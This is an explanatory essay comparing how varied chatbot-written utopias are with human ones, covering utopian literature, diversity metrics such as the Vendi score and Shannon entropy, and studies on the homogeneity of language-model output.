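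Morris wrote *News from Nowhere* partly in reply to *Looking Backward* (1888), by the American novelist Edward Bellamy, which he disliked intensely. In Bellamy's novel, the nation is the only employer and organises everyone of working age into an "industrial army". Morris was trying to differ from an existing utopia, whereas a student filling in a questionnaire doesn't see anyone else's answers. To repeat this selection with a chatbot, one would have to have it write thousands of utopias, showing it the earlier ones each time, and keep the three that readers still found interesting a century later.

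Published utopias are also less varied in some respects than the table suggests. More, Fourier and Morris all wanted to replace the economic system around them with a more cooperative one. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Utopian Socialism* notes that many versions of utopia have been visions of a socialist society. It also describes More's republic as having overcome all social conflict and distress, so the calm agreement criticized in chatbots' utopias appeared in a human one about five centuries earlier.

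The books are more useful as a source of questions. Each author specifies who owns the land and who can make someone else work, so a reader can see where they differ. Two chatbot texts that never mention ownership can't differ on it, so they will look alike to a coder who counts shared themes, even though the model might have given them different economies if someone had asked.

### Which human visions the chatbots resemble

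Fernando and colleagues looked for types of ideal society, but Lantta did not sort the chatbots' texts into types. The following comparison of those texts with the four human profiles therefore involves some guesswork, inferred from Lantta's theme counts and quotations.

The Modern Green utopia is probably the closest match, because the preferable futures tend to combine care for nature with trust in technology. Several of the quoted ones also reject materialism, much as sufficiency theorists recommend. The Futurist utopia is also well represented, since half of the preferable futures contain transhumanist elements. Many texts combine the two, and if a coder had to choose one label for each text, a fair number might be labelled Modern Green despite their Futurist elements.

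The Religious utopia appears to be missing. Lantta found no terms connected with Christianity in the collection. The mindfulness and holistic health in the texts might appeal to many people who call themselves spiritual, but the texts offer almost nothing to someone who wants a society to live by God's law.

A Primitivist utopia is just as hard to find. The simple life in one of Deepseek's preferable futures comes closest, but the passages Lantta quotes do not suggest that anyone there has given up modern technology.

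Whether these absences count as a failing depends on whose visions the chatbots' are compared with. Religion was not a main theme for Kantenbacher and colleagues' students, who also ranked religious groups as the least influential of 13 kinds of actor in shaping the future. Lantta observes that religion played little part in the Finnish interviews either, and that the chatbots in some ways gave more space to religion and its substitutes than these young adults did. Compared with students in Finland and the United States, the chatbots give religion a typical or even slightly larger place. They look narrow next to the four-country samples, in which a religious utopia was one of the main types.

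The students also answered different questions from those about utopias. A person can leave religion out of a forecast for the United States and still want a more religious society. Researchers can also easily steer people towards including a theme. *The perspective of youth* (2025) analyses the futures that 22 young people from all the United Nations regions imagined at a workshop on biodiversity. The participants came from diverse cultures, but the organisers had asked for desirable futures for nature and supplied frameworks for thinking about them, so the results were almost certain to be green.

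In a hypothetical group of 100 people, suppose 40 want a Modern Green society, 30 a Futurist one, 20 a Religious one and 10 a Primitivist one. A chatbot covers only two of these four profiles, describing a Modern Green society 70% of the time and a Futurist one 30% of the time. If each person asks once, about 28 of the Greens and 9 of the Futurists will get the type of utopia they want, 37 people in total. If each person instead reads the vision of someone picked at random from the group, only about 30 will.

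So the chatbot would match its readers' wishes more often than another person would, and users might rate it highly in a survey. But the 30 people who want a religious or primitivist society would never get a description of one, however often they asked. Human visions can therefore be quite concentrated and still include minority views that a chatbot omits.

### The objection that people converge too

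Even if all this is true, the complaint about chatbots may be overblown. Four profiles for four countries is not many. American students wrote mainly about three subjects, two of which, the environment and technology, also appear in the Finnish interviews. Lantta also allows that people may be no more diverse than the models, citing surveys and essays by young people.

The overlap is to be expected because young adults write a large part of the internet, which the models learned from. Lantta also cites research by Rasa, Lavonen and Laherto (2023), who found that young people's images of the future often give humans limited influence over technology. This would mean that the chatbots exaggerate a human habit when they let technology drive events. *Young people's technological images of the future* (Rasa and Laherto, 2022) similarly raises the possibility that talk of technological progress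 dominates discussion of the future.

Lantta thinks the chatbots do better in one respect. People who imagine the future often assume that human nature will stay the same, whereas the chatbots' preferable futures describe changes in what people value. This is a fair point, although the changes in the quoted passages are mostly towards compassion, connection and personal growth. None of the passages describes a society that has come to value honour, obedience or military glory, as many past societies did.

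The objection is strongest against Lantta's argument from six recurring themes, since people's answers also reduce to a short list. It is weaker when applied to combinations of those themes or to what people would give up for them. Danielle, Brendan and Michael would probably all select safety, education and science from a list, but each puts a different one first.

In *What do we want in a good society?*, the sociologist Kenworthy argues that there is nothing close to a consensus about which aims to prioritise, and that rich countries pursue them in varying combinations. Philosophers disagree too. John Rawls proposed choosing a society without knowing one's abilities or wealth in it, and concluded that a rational person would prioritise basic liberties, equal opportunity and the well-being of the worst off. Kenworthy points out that others reject that conclusion. Amartya Sen, for example,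 considers arguments about the ideal society a distraction from improving existing ones.

The format of the chatbots' answers makes it easy to avoid such choices. A list with separate headings for health, nature, technology and community can include improvements under each heading without showing where they conflict, such as when a new hospital would have to be built on a wetland or a village with strong traditions might not welcome everyone. The students' questionnaires and the magazine's question also let people avoid trade-offs. To compare priorities, researchers would have to ask both people and models what they would give up, for example whether they would accept lower incomes for cleaner rivers.

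## How the diversity of a set of visions is measured

So far, the comparison between people's visions and chatbots' has relied on lists of themes and on judgements about which types of society resemble each other. To show that one set of visions is more varied than another, researchers need to express the diversity of each set as a number. There are several ways to calculate it, and they can rank the same two sets in opposite orders.

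"Diversity" covers several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) adopts Andrew Stirling's 2007 scheme, which has three components. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. A thousand utopias may include ten kinds of society, but the balance is poor if 990 of them describe the same kind. The disparity is low if all ten kinds are garden cities that differ only in street width.

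### Average distance between texts

The most common measure based on meaning starts by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. For n texts with embeddings v₁ to vₙ, the measure is the average over all pairs:

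average distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ [1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)]

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) uses these pairwise distances to compare models' answers to creativity tests with people's. The method takes little work, and nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a theme.

Two sets of texts can have the same average distance between pairs even if one contains many more different visions. Suppose a set of a hundred texts consists of fifty copies of one utopia and fifty copies of another, and the distance between the two utopias is 1. Copies of the same utopia have a distance of 0, and about half of all pairs combine the two utopias, so the average distance is about 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for a set of a hundred different utopias in which every pair is at a distance of 0.5.

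Su and colleagues tested 21 measures of this general kind. They built sequences of five datasets in which only one of variety, balance or disparity increased, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Some datasets were artificial points and others were sentences from Wikipedia. Average pairwise distance did fairly well on the artificial points, but its correlation with the correct order fell by roughly half on the sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using this measure.

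The results also depended on which program made the embeddings. Average distance detected changes in balance poorly with one program and well with another. An embedding designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in meaning at all. The test used single sentences, so it is unknown whether the same measures would do best on whole utopias of several hundred words.

### The Vendi score

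The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many completely different texts a set is worth. It starts with a table K that gives the similarity of every text to every other, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by the number of texts, n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that one independent pattern accounts for. The score is

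Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where terms with an eigenvalue of zero count as zero. For two texts with a similarity of s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the texts have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If they are identical, the score is 1. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4.

The Vendi score distinguishes the two sets that average distance could not. The set with fifty copies of each utopia scores 2, while the set of a hundred different texts scores about 19 rather than 100 because those texts are still moderately similar to one another. In tests by Su and colleagues, the Vendi score consistently performed better than average distance, though a measure that links the embeddings into a network did better still on Wikipedia sentences.

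Errors in the similarities lead to errors in the score. If every chatbot answer has the headings "Health", "Environment" and "Technology", an embedding may make the answers look more alike than the societies they describe. The score also depends on the number of texts. Ten texts with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair score about 5, while a hundred such texts score about 19, so the scores of a small human sample and a large model sample are not comparable.

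### Counting themes

A third approach uses categories that a reader can check. If a proportion pᵢ of the texts belongs to category i, the Shannon entropy of the set is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is calculated here with natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. It is zero if all texts fall into one category, and it grows as they spread over more categories and more evenly. Because few people find nats intuitive, ecologists often convert entropy, H, into an effective number, exp(H), which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. Two categories have an effective number of 2 if the texts are split evenly between them, and about 1.4 if the split is 90% to 10%.

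*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure because a set with an effective number of 40 is twice as diverse as one with 20, whereas doubling the entropy doesn't mean doubling the diversity. The paper applies it to factual claims, using one language model to break each answer into separate claims and another to group claims that imply each other. The grouping was good but imperfect. When a language model checked claims that had been left out of a group, it judged that about 14% of them should have been included. A similar procedure could extract claims from utopias, such as "everyone owns the land together".

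The Vendi score applies the same formula to eigenvalues instead of proportions. The two measures agree if texts in the same category are identical and texts in different categories have nothing in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this link to the Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to rare categories.

Measuring how the texts differ requires counting combinations of themes rather than how often each theme occurs. Treating each theme's share of Lantta's 347 theme occurrences as pᵢ gives an effective number of about 5.7 out of a possible 6. But the result would have been 6 if all 108 texts had contained all six themes, even though every text would then have had the same combination.

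### A worked example

Six themes that can each be present or absent allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Lantta's thesis lists how many texts have each combination but does not give an effective number, so the one below comes from applying the formula to the published counts.

The 108 texts fall into 32 of the 64 combinations. The two most common, with 13 texts each, are digital humanism with transhumanism, and both of these with secular humanism. Twelve combinations occur only once.

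| Texts sharing a combination | Number of such combinations | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 0.510 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.193 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.591 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.520 |
| Total: 108 texts | 32 | 3.065 |

For example, a combination with 13 texts has p = 13/108, or about 0.12, and contributes −0.12 × ln 0.12, or about 0.255. Two such combinations contribute 0.510. The total of about 3.07 nats gives an effective number of about 21, which means the texts are as diverse in this respect as if they were spread evenly over 21 combinations. Two other Hill numbers show how much the result depends on the weight given to rare combinations. Counting every combination equally gives 32, while 1/Σpᵢ², which weights common combinations more heavily, gives about 16.

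The effective number of 21 underestimates the diversity of what the chatbots could produce, because 108 texts are bound to miss some of the rarer combinations. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment, adds (32 − 1)/(2 × 108) to H and raises the effective number to about 25. It assumes that the texts are independent, but they are not, because each conversation produced four of them.

Lantta's texts can also be compared with texts in which each theme is just as common but appears independently of the others. The entropy of such texts is the sum of the entropies for the six themes, about 3.79 nats, which gives an effective number of about 44. That figure assumes an unlimited supply of texts. A sample of 108 would have an effective number of roughly 33, which is a fairer comparison for 21.

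The gap between 21 and 33 means that certain themes tend to appear together, such as nature and spirituality. Even if the themes were independent, 108 texts would leave about 22 of the 64 combinations empty, so the 32 missing combinations, which Lantta also takes as a sign of limited diversity, are weaker evidence than they seem.

These results don't show that the chatbots' visions are narrow. People's themes probably tend to occur together too, and without human texts coded in the same way, we can't tell whether 21 is high or low. The figure also combines responses from three chatbots about three kinds of future, including responses to follow-up requests for something different, so it doesn't measure how varied one model's responses to one request are. Restricting it to the 36 preferable futures would leave too few texts for so many combinations.

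Categories that suit only the chatbots' texts could hide differences among human texts, even if both were coded in the same way. Suppose 90 of 108 people mentioned none of Lantta's six themes, while the other 18 each mentioned a different combination. The effective number would be about 2.5, even if the 90 had described 90 different economies. Researchers therefore need to build the list of themes from both sets of texts.

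### New ideas from each added text

Instead of a single number, researchers can plot how many different ideas they have found after reading one text, two texts and so on. The order of reading affects the curve, so the usual practice is to average over all orders. If idea i appears in nᵢ of n texts, the expected number of different ideas in m texts picked at random is

S(m) = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)]

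where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all m texts lack the idea. Treating each combination in Lantta's table as an idea, ten texts would contain about 8 combinations, 54 texts about 23, and all 108 contain 32. By the end, each further text adds only about 0.11 of a new combination, or one for every nine texts.

A curve that flattens early means that new texts mostly repeat what earlier ones contained. The curve shows how soon a reader would stop finding anything new, which is relevant to the worry that people will keep getting the same utopia. Wenger and Kenett cite work by Moon, Green and Kushlev that compared college essays by people and models, partly by the new ideas each essay contributed.

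But the curve depends on how finely the coder divides ideas, since solar roofs and solar farms could count as one idea or two. A slip, such as a landlocked city famous for its harbour, also counts as much as a brilliant proposal.

Comparing two sets of equal size can also mislead, as Wright and colleagues explain. A hundred texts may contain almost all the ideas a repetitive model would produce, while a hundred from a more varied source would still miss many of its rare ones. The comparison therefore understates how much the two sources differ in diversity.

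Their solution is to estimate coverage, which is the proportion of the source's future output that would belong to categories already seen. With f₁ categories seen once and f₂ seen twice among n items, the estimate is

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

In Lantta's table, 12 combinations occur once and 8 occur twice, so coverage is about 89%. If one kept producing texts in the same way, roughly one in nine would have a combination that has not yet appeared. Wright and colleagues remove items at random from the better-covered sets until all sets have the same coverage, then compare the sets' effective numbers.

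This is not always possible. For example, the web pages that Wright and colleagues used as a baseline often had lower coverage than the models' answers, so the measured diversity of those pages was a minimum. A set of human utopias could have the same problem, since a small sample may contain many unusual ideas that appear only once.

### Scenario Diversity Analysis

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes Scenario Diversity Analysis, a method from futures research that compares the content of scenarios instead of their wording. The analyst chooses variables and lists the states each can take. For a utopia, one variable might be who owns the land, with households, companies and the public as possible states. The method then looks for a small set of feasible scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible.

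Carlsen and colleagues wanted to avoid sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and sets that arbitrarily mix cautious and extreme scenarios. When they applied the method to earlier storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they found that the storylines could have been more diverse.

*AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) gives distances between the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which are storylines about the world up to 2100 that climate researchers use. A larger distance means that two storylines differ more.

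| | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 (sustainability) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| SSP2 (middle of the road) | | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| SSP3 (regional rivalry) | | | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SSP4 (inequality) | | | | 4.8 |

The ten distances average about 4.2. The sustainable world and the world of regional rivalry are furthest apart, and the middle-of-the-road and unequal worlds are closest. Someone who cares mainly about equality might consider the closest two very different, so the distances depend on which variables the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets.

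Carlsen's brief gives no formula for the distances. The decimals suggest that the method does more than count differences, but for utopias a plain count would be a reasonable start:

d(A, B) = the number of variables on which A and B have different states

Carlsen also asked ChatGPT 3.5 to compare the five storylines, which took less than 15 minutes. It correctly identified SSP2 and SSP4 as similar and SSP3 as unusual, and Carlsen considers its performance relatively good. But it described both SSP1 and SSP5 as focusing on sustainable development, although SSP5 describes rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. A chatbot used to code visions of the future could make two utopias look more alike by giving both a description that fits only one.

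Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, applied the method to six major sets of scenarios, which did relatively well. They also point out that adding scenarios can cover more of the possible futures but can also add near-duplicates. Sets like these are a poor baseline for chatbots because experts design a handful of scenarios to differ from one another, whereas people who use a chatbot separately do nothing to make its answers differ.

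Even professional scenarios look repetitive if the categories are broad enough. According to Carlsen, the vast majority of scenarios about sustainable development fit into six archetypes, including business as usual, regional competition and global sustainable development. So if chatbots' utopias also fit into six types, that would not show that they are less varied than professional scenarios.

### Making the comparison fair

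Whichever measure researchers use, people and models should answer the same request at about the same length. A theme is more likely to appear in a longer text. If each sentence has a 2% chance of mentioning religion, religion will appear in about 18% of ten-sentence answers and about 55% of 40-sentence answers. The longer answers would seem more religious only because they are longer.

Format matters for similar reasons. Wenger and Kenett chose creativity tests over short stories partly because models may share habits of style that make their stories look alike. Their tests ask for lists of words or uses for an object, so all the answers have much the same structure. Utopias would lose most of their content as word lists, but researchers could ask both people and models for 300 words of ordinary prose without headings. Having a chatbot rewrite all the texts in one style would be riskier,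 because it might make the ideas more alike too.

The choice of whom to sample depends on the claim.

| Claim | Model answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot narrows the range of visions that people read | 100 from one chatbot | One each from 100 people |
| A chatbot repeats itself more than a person does | 100 from one chatbot | 100 from one person |
| Different chatbots give similar answers | One each from many chatbots | One each from the same number of people |

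A fair comparison with one person is difficult because, by the hundredth request, a person remembers their previous answers, is probably bored, and may write something absurd just to be different. A chatbot asked in a fresh conversation each time doesn't remember its previous answers. Asking it repeatedly within one conversation, as Lantta did, is closer to what the person experiences, though the chatbot still doesn't get bored.

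When researchers compare chatbots, they should not count related models as separate sources. Wenger and Kenett tested 22 models, but their statistical tests compared only seven, each from a different company, with 102 people. Seven models give 21 pairs and 102 people give 5,151, but those 5,151 pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 101 of them. Researchers should therefore calculate uncertainty from the number of people or models, not the number of pairs.

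Human texts should come from everyone who answered, since picking the most interesting ones would inflate their variety. It is also getting harder to be sure that people wrote them. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 online participants as suspected bots, and note that some of the rest might still have used a language model. As a check, they also used answers people had given in person before chatbots became common, but those answers were public, so the models may have been trained on them.

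The coders should not know which texts came from a model. Someone who expects chatbots to be bland might put two vague passages about community in the same category if a chatbot wrote them, but look for a subtle difference if students did. Removing headings and other giveaways would help, although coders might still recognise a chatbot's style. At least two people should code each text separately and report how often they agree.

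### Same institutions, different words

The coders also need to look at institutions, meaning the rules about who owns things, who works and who decides. Measures of wording can miss these rules entirely. Consider two invented utopias:

> Gulls circle the harbour at Saltmere. Its boats, looms and bakeries belong to the whole town. Everyone over sixteen works three mornings a week for the same allowance, which the sick also receive. Each spring, a lottery picks twelve residents to make the rules. Neighbours who quarrel go before a jury, and anyone unhappy may leave with a year's food.

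> Saturn's rings fill the windows of Station Nine. The crew owns every reactor, greenhouse and foundry in common. Adults must work about ten hours a week, and everyone receives equal credits, including patients in the infirmary. Every January, a computer picks ten people at random to govern for a year. Panels of ordinary crew members settle disputes. Anyone who wants to leave can take a shuttle, with full provisions.

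These texts share almost no words except ones like "the" and "of", and an embedding would probably place them far apart. But the distance between the two utopias is zero when measured on six variables, because they match on all of them. In both societies, the community owns the workplaces, adults work part-time, and everyone gets the same income. Both also choose a small government by lot each year, have ordinary members settle disputes, and let people leave with supplies.

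Texts that describe very different societies can also have similar embeddings. If "the Harbour Company" owned Saltmere's boats instead of "the whole town", and "the Company" picked the twelve rule-makers instead of "a lottery", the text would describe a town run by its employer. Those few words would matter a great deal to the residents but might barely change the embedding.

Counting institutions also misses some differences, since life by the sea and life in orbit would be very different even under identical rules. It is therefore worth reporting both a measure of institutions and a measure of general meaning.

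Many real texts will also leave some variables blank. If blanks count as matches, vague utopias look alike, and if blanks are ignored, there may be little left to compare. Researchers could avoid this by asking people and models the same follow-up questions, such as who owns the workplaces and what happens to someone who refuses to work. The answers would be easier to compare, but some would be about matters the writer had never considered part of a utopia.

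## People and models answering the same open-ended questions

Nobody appears to have collected utopias from both people and models and compared their variety with measures like these. Researchers have made the comparison for other open-ended tasks, such as finding uses for a hammer or writing a college essay, and the models' answers are usually more alike than people's. Whether the same holds for utopias depends on how much those tasks resemble describing a good society.

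### Creativity tests

Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start with a word such as "snow" and keep writing the next word that the previous one brings to mind, for up to 20 words. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

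For each prompt, the researchers merged everything a participant had written, turned it into an embedding, and calculated the cosine distance between each pair of people and each pair of models.

| Test | Average distance, people | Average distance, models | Originality, people | Originality, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.738 | 0.459 | 0.696 | 0.711 |
| Forward Flow | 0.835 | 0.534 | 0.637 | 0.603 |
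| Divergent Association | 0.819 | 0.665 | 0.753 | 0.801 |

The models' answers were more alike than the people's on all three tests, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Seven models is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

Taken one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's. Models scored slightly higher on two tests, and people scored higher on Forward Flow. A program, rather than human judges, scored originality from distances in meaning. Earlier research found that this method closely matches human ratings, but a nonsensical use for a fork could still score well, so the scores are weaker evidence of creativity in the ordinary sense.

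Part of the gap in variety came from the form of the answers. When the researchers kept only one-word uses from the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance was 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. This reduced the gap by about half, from 0.28 to 0.14, although single words also convey less of an idea.

Choosing models from different companies added almost no variety. On a longer list of objects, five Llama models, all from Meta, had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models. Answers that other people had given in person, before chatbots became common, were roughly as varied as those from the online sample, so the variety in people's answers doesn't seem to be peculiar to that sample.

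Because each model counts as one participant, this experiment measures how similar different models' answers are, not how much one chatbot would repeat itself if a hundred users asked it about the same fork.

### Essays and stories

College admissions essays are closer to utopias in length and in how much the writer can choose. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) analysed 2,200 of them, written by people or by OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the summary in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, despite attempts to make GPT-4's essays more varied. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) adds that as the collection grew, each new essay's contribution fell faster for GPT-4 than for people.

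This comparison is well suited to examining the worry about influence because it compares many answers from one model with answers from many people. But applicants write about their own lives, which differ, whereas GPT-4 has to invent a life. A utopia depends less on the writer's own life, so the difference in variety between human and GPT-4 answers could well be smaller for utopias.

The applicants that models invent may also resemble some real applicants more than others. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), cites a finding by Alvero and colleagues that model-written admissions essays disproportionately reflect affluent groups.

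One result in *emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a software tool for measuring diversity, seems to contradict these findings. The paper compares samples of about 800 essays by people and by models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was 0.825 for people's essays and 0.824 for models', and the Vendi scores were also close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. Only style differed clearly, with an average distance of 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models.

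At face value, the models' essays were uniform in style but as varied in content as people's. However, the samples mix topics, and two essays on different topics will be far apart whoever wrote them. With 20 equally common topics, about 95% of pairs would combine two topics, so even if the models' essays on each topic were closer together by 0.1, the average distance across all pairs would fall by only 0.005. The models could therefore have repeated themselves a good deal within each topic, which is what matters when many people ask for a utopia. The result still suggests that a uniform style can make texts seem more alike than their ideas are.

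In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) come closer to separating ideas from style. They compared stories by ten models with human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas for others to write up. They used human readers and three automatic methods to measure how similar the narratives were. The models' narratives were consistently more alike than the human ones, and the most advanced models in particular converged on a generic "mean" narrative. Such a story can resemble many individual human stories, but a hundred like it would have less range than a hundred human ones.

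Forum writers differ from most people, though. They write for pleasure, and they can see the other replies to a prompt, which gives them a reason to write something different. Survey respondents asked about the good society have no such reason, so their answers may be more alike than the forum's stories.

### Questions about what people want

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a paper on detecting survey participants who use language models, compares human and model-written answers to a question from a survey about drones. Participants described how they wanted drone operators to handle their data. This question is more like a request for a utopia because it is about preferences and does not call for originality.

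| | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 12 words | 31 words |
| Median number of themes | 1 | 4 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.347 | 0.535 |
| Wanted their data deleted | 29.6% | 11.1% |

The typical model answer covered four times as many themes as the typical human answer, yet the models' answers were more alike. Length probably explains some of this, since longer answers have more room to overlap. But thorough answers can also reduce variety. If every answer mentions consent, security and openness, a second one adds little, while people who each mention a single concern may mention different ones. The short utopias in Scientific American differed from the chatbots' texts in the same way.

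Requests for deletion were also much less common in the models' answers than in people's. A chatbot can therefore produce longer and more balanced answers than people do while underrepresenting something many people want.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares models' output with the human writing available to train them. Models wrote only positive reviews of some books that people had disagreed about. Such narrowing is sometimes useful, as when models wrote efficient code more often than people had. In a utopia, however, the equivalent of leaving out bad reviews would be leaving out citizens who dislike how their society works.

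Asking a model for a particular group's views may not make its answers as varied as people's. According to Sourati and colleagues, existing research suggests that models asked this way often reproduce the group's average opinion and miss the differences within it. A chatbot could therefore describe a typical religious utopia without showing how much believers disagree about what it should contain.

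### Real questions, with no human answers

The best-known study of repetitive answers from models has no human answers for comparison. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended questions and requests that people had sent to chatbots. They selected 100, including requests for a joke, a motto and one meaning of life, and had each of more than 70 models respond to each one 50 times. They describe 25 of the models in detail.

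For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Answers to randomly chosen, unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers were identical. For example, two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

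The paper's most famous example is the request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers, which formed two groups when the researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Time was a river in the larger group and a weaver in the smaller one.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* disputes this description after examining answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, with many other rare comparisons, such as "time is a thief", making up the rest. This makes the models look even more repetitive on the most common idea, but it also shows that the original answers included alternatives.

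The reanalysis also tested 15 newer models on time and 11 other topics, such as love, food and the internet. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers about time. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. But each model's own answers were more alike on time than on any other topic, so time is a poor stand-in for open-ended requests in general.

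The comparison with unrelated requests has a more serious problem. Two answers to one request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more similar than a joke and a motto even if their ideas differ. To allow for this, the reanalysis compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average similarities that Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore about what one would expect from answers with different ideas.

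Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. The newer models were not noticeably more varied than the older ones, with an average similarity within each model of about 0.8.

None of this shows that people's answers would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and many of a hundred people given the same request might also mention it. To find out, researchers collected human answers to three requests online, but they excluded the answers from the reanalysis because they suspected that models had written most of them.

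About 22% of the 26,000 requests are speculative or hypothetical, and many of these are close to the subject of utopias, such as how society might evolve if telepathy became possible, or how AI will change the way people interact in 50 years. The main similarity scores combine all types of request, so they don't show whether models are more or less repetitive on speculative questions.

In a check on 42 models, Jiang and colleagues separated out requests for which at least one of three human raters thought more than 20 different answers would be reasonable. Answers to these requests had an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest, so more open questions drew only slightly more varied answers. Rewording a question also added little variety. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to paraphrases. If the same pattern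 holds for utopias, differences in how users phrase their requests will not be enough to produce very different societies.

### Facts from chatbots and from the web

Wright and colleagues measured how varied models' claims about the world are. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons, K-pop and historical events in 12 countries. They used 200 different prompts for each topic and extracted about 70 million claims from the 1.7 million answers.

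The most varied model was OpenAI's GPT-5. On average, its answers about a topic had an effective number of 2,621 claims, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 web pages in a Google search. The web pages were therefore at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which is equivalent to GPT-5 being at least 15.7% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the research, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly describes GPT-5's information as 18.7% less varied.

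In every family of models in the study except Qwen, newer versions tended to produce more varied claims than older ones. Gemma 3, from Google, and GPT-5 made the largest gains. But larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, the estimated effective number was about 24% higher for small models and about 20% lower for large ones.

The improvement over time does not necessarily conflict with the reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind*, in which newer models were as repetitive as older ones, because the two tests measure different things. A model could give a wider range of facts across 200 differently worded prompts and still choose the river nearly every time someone asks for a metaphor.

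Web pages are only a loose human baseline, because they show what a reader could find by searching rather than what people would write if asked the 200 questions. The researchers also excluded creative-writing prompts. Variety in facts is not always desirable, since a model should give the correct date for the fall of the Berlin Wall every time, but the question of who should own the orchards in an ideal society has no correct answer.

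The findings about whose facts appear may be more relevant to utopias. For five of eight countries, the models' English answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the Wikipedia in the country's own language, and the reverse was true for none. Ideas about a good society that were written down mostly in other languages could be similarly scarce in AI-generated utopias.

### From these tasks to utopias

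On most of the tasks for which researchers had human answers, the models' answers were less varied than people's. A request for a utopia is also open-ended, so by analogy, models' utopias are probably less varied too. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgments, similarly cites some of the same research as suggesting that homogeneity may be a broader property of language models.

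How convincing this is depends on the baseline in each case and on how much the answers resemble utopias.

| Source | Human baseline | Long answers? | About what people want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and Kenett | People taking the same tests | No | No |
| Moon, Green and Kushlev | People's admissions essays | Yes | Partly |
| Thennal and Hatzel | People's stories on a forum | Yes | No |
| *emb-diversity* | People's essays on the same topics | Yes | Depends on the topic |
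| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | People's survey answers | No | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | None | Mostly short | Sometimes |
| Wright and colleagues | Web pages | Yes | No |

None of these studies combines long answers, a question about the ideal society and a human baseline. But the models' answers varied less than people's in creativity tests, stories and a survey about preferences, so a peculiarity of one task probably doesn't explain the pattern.

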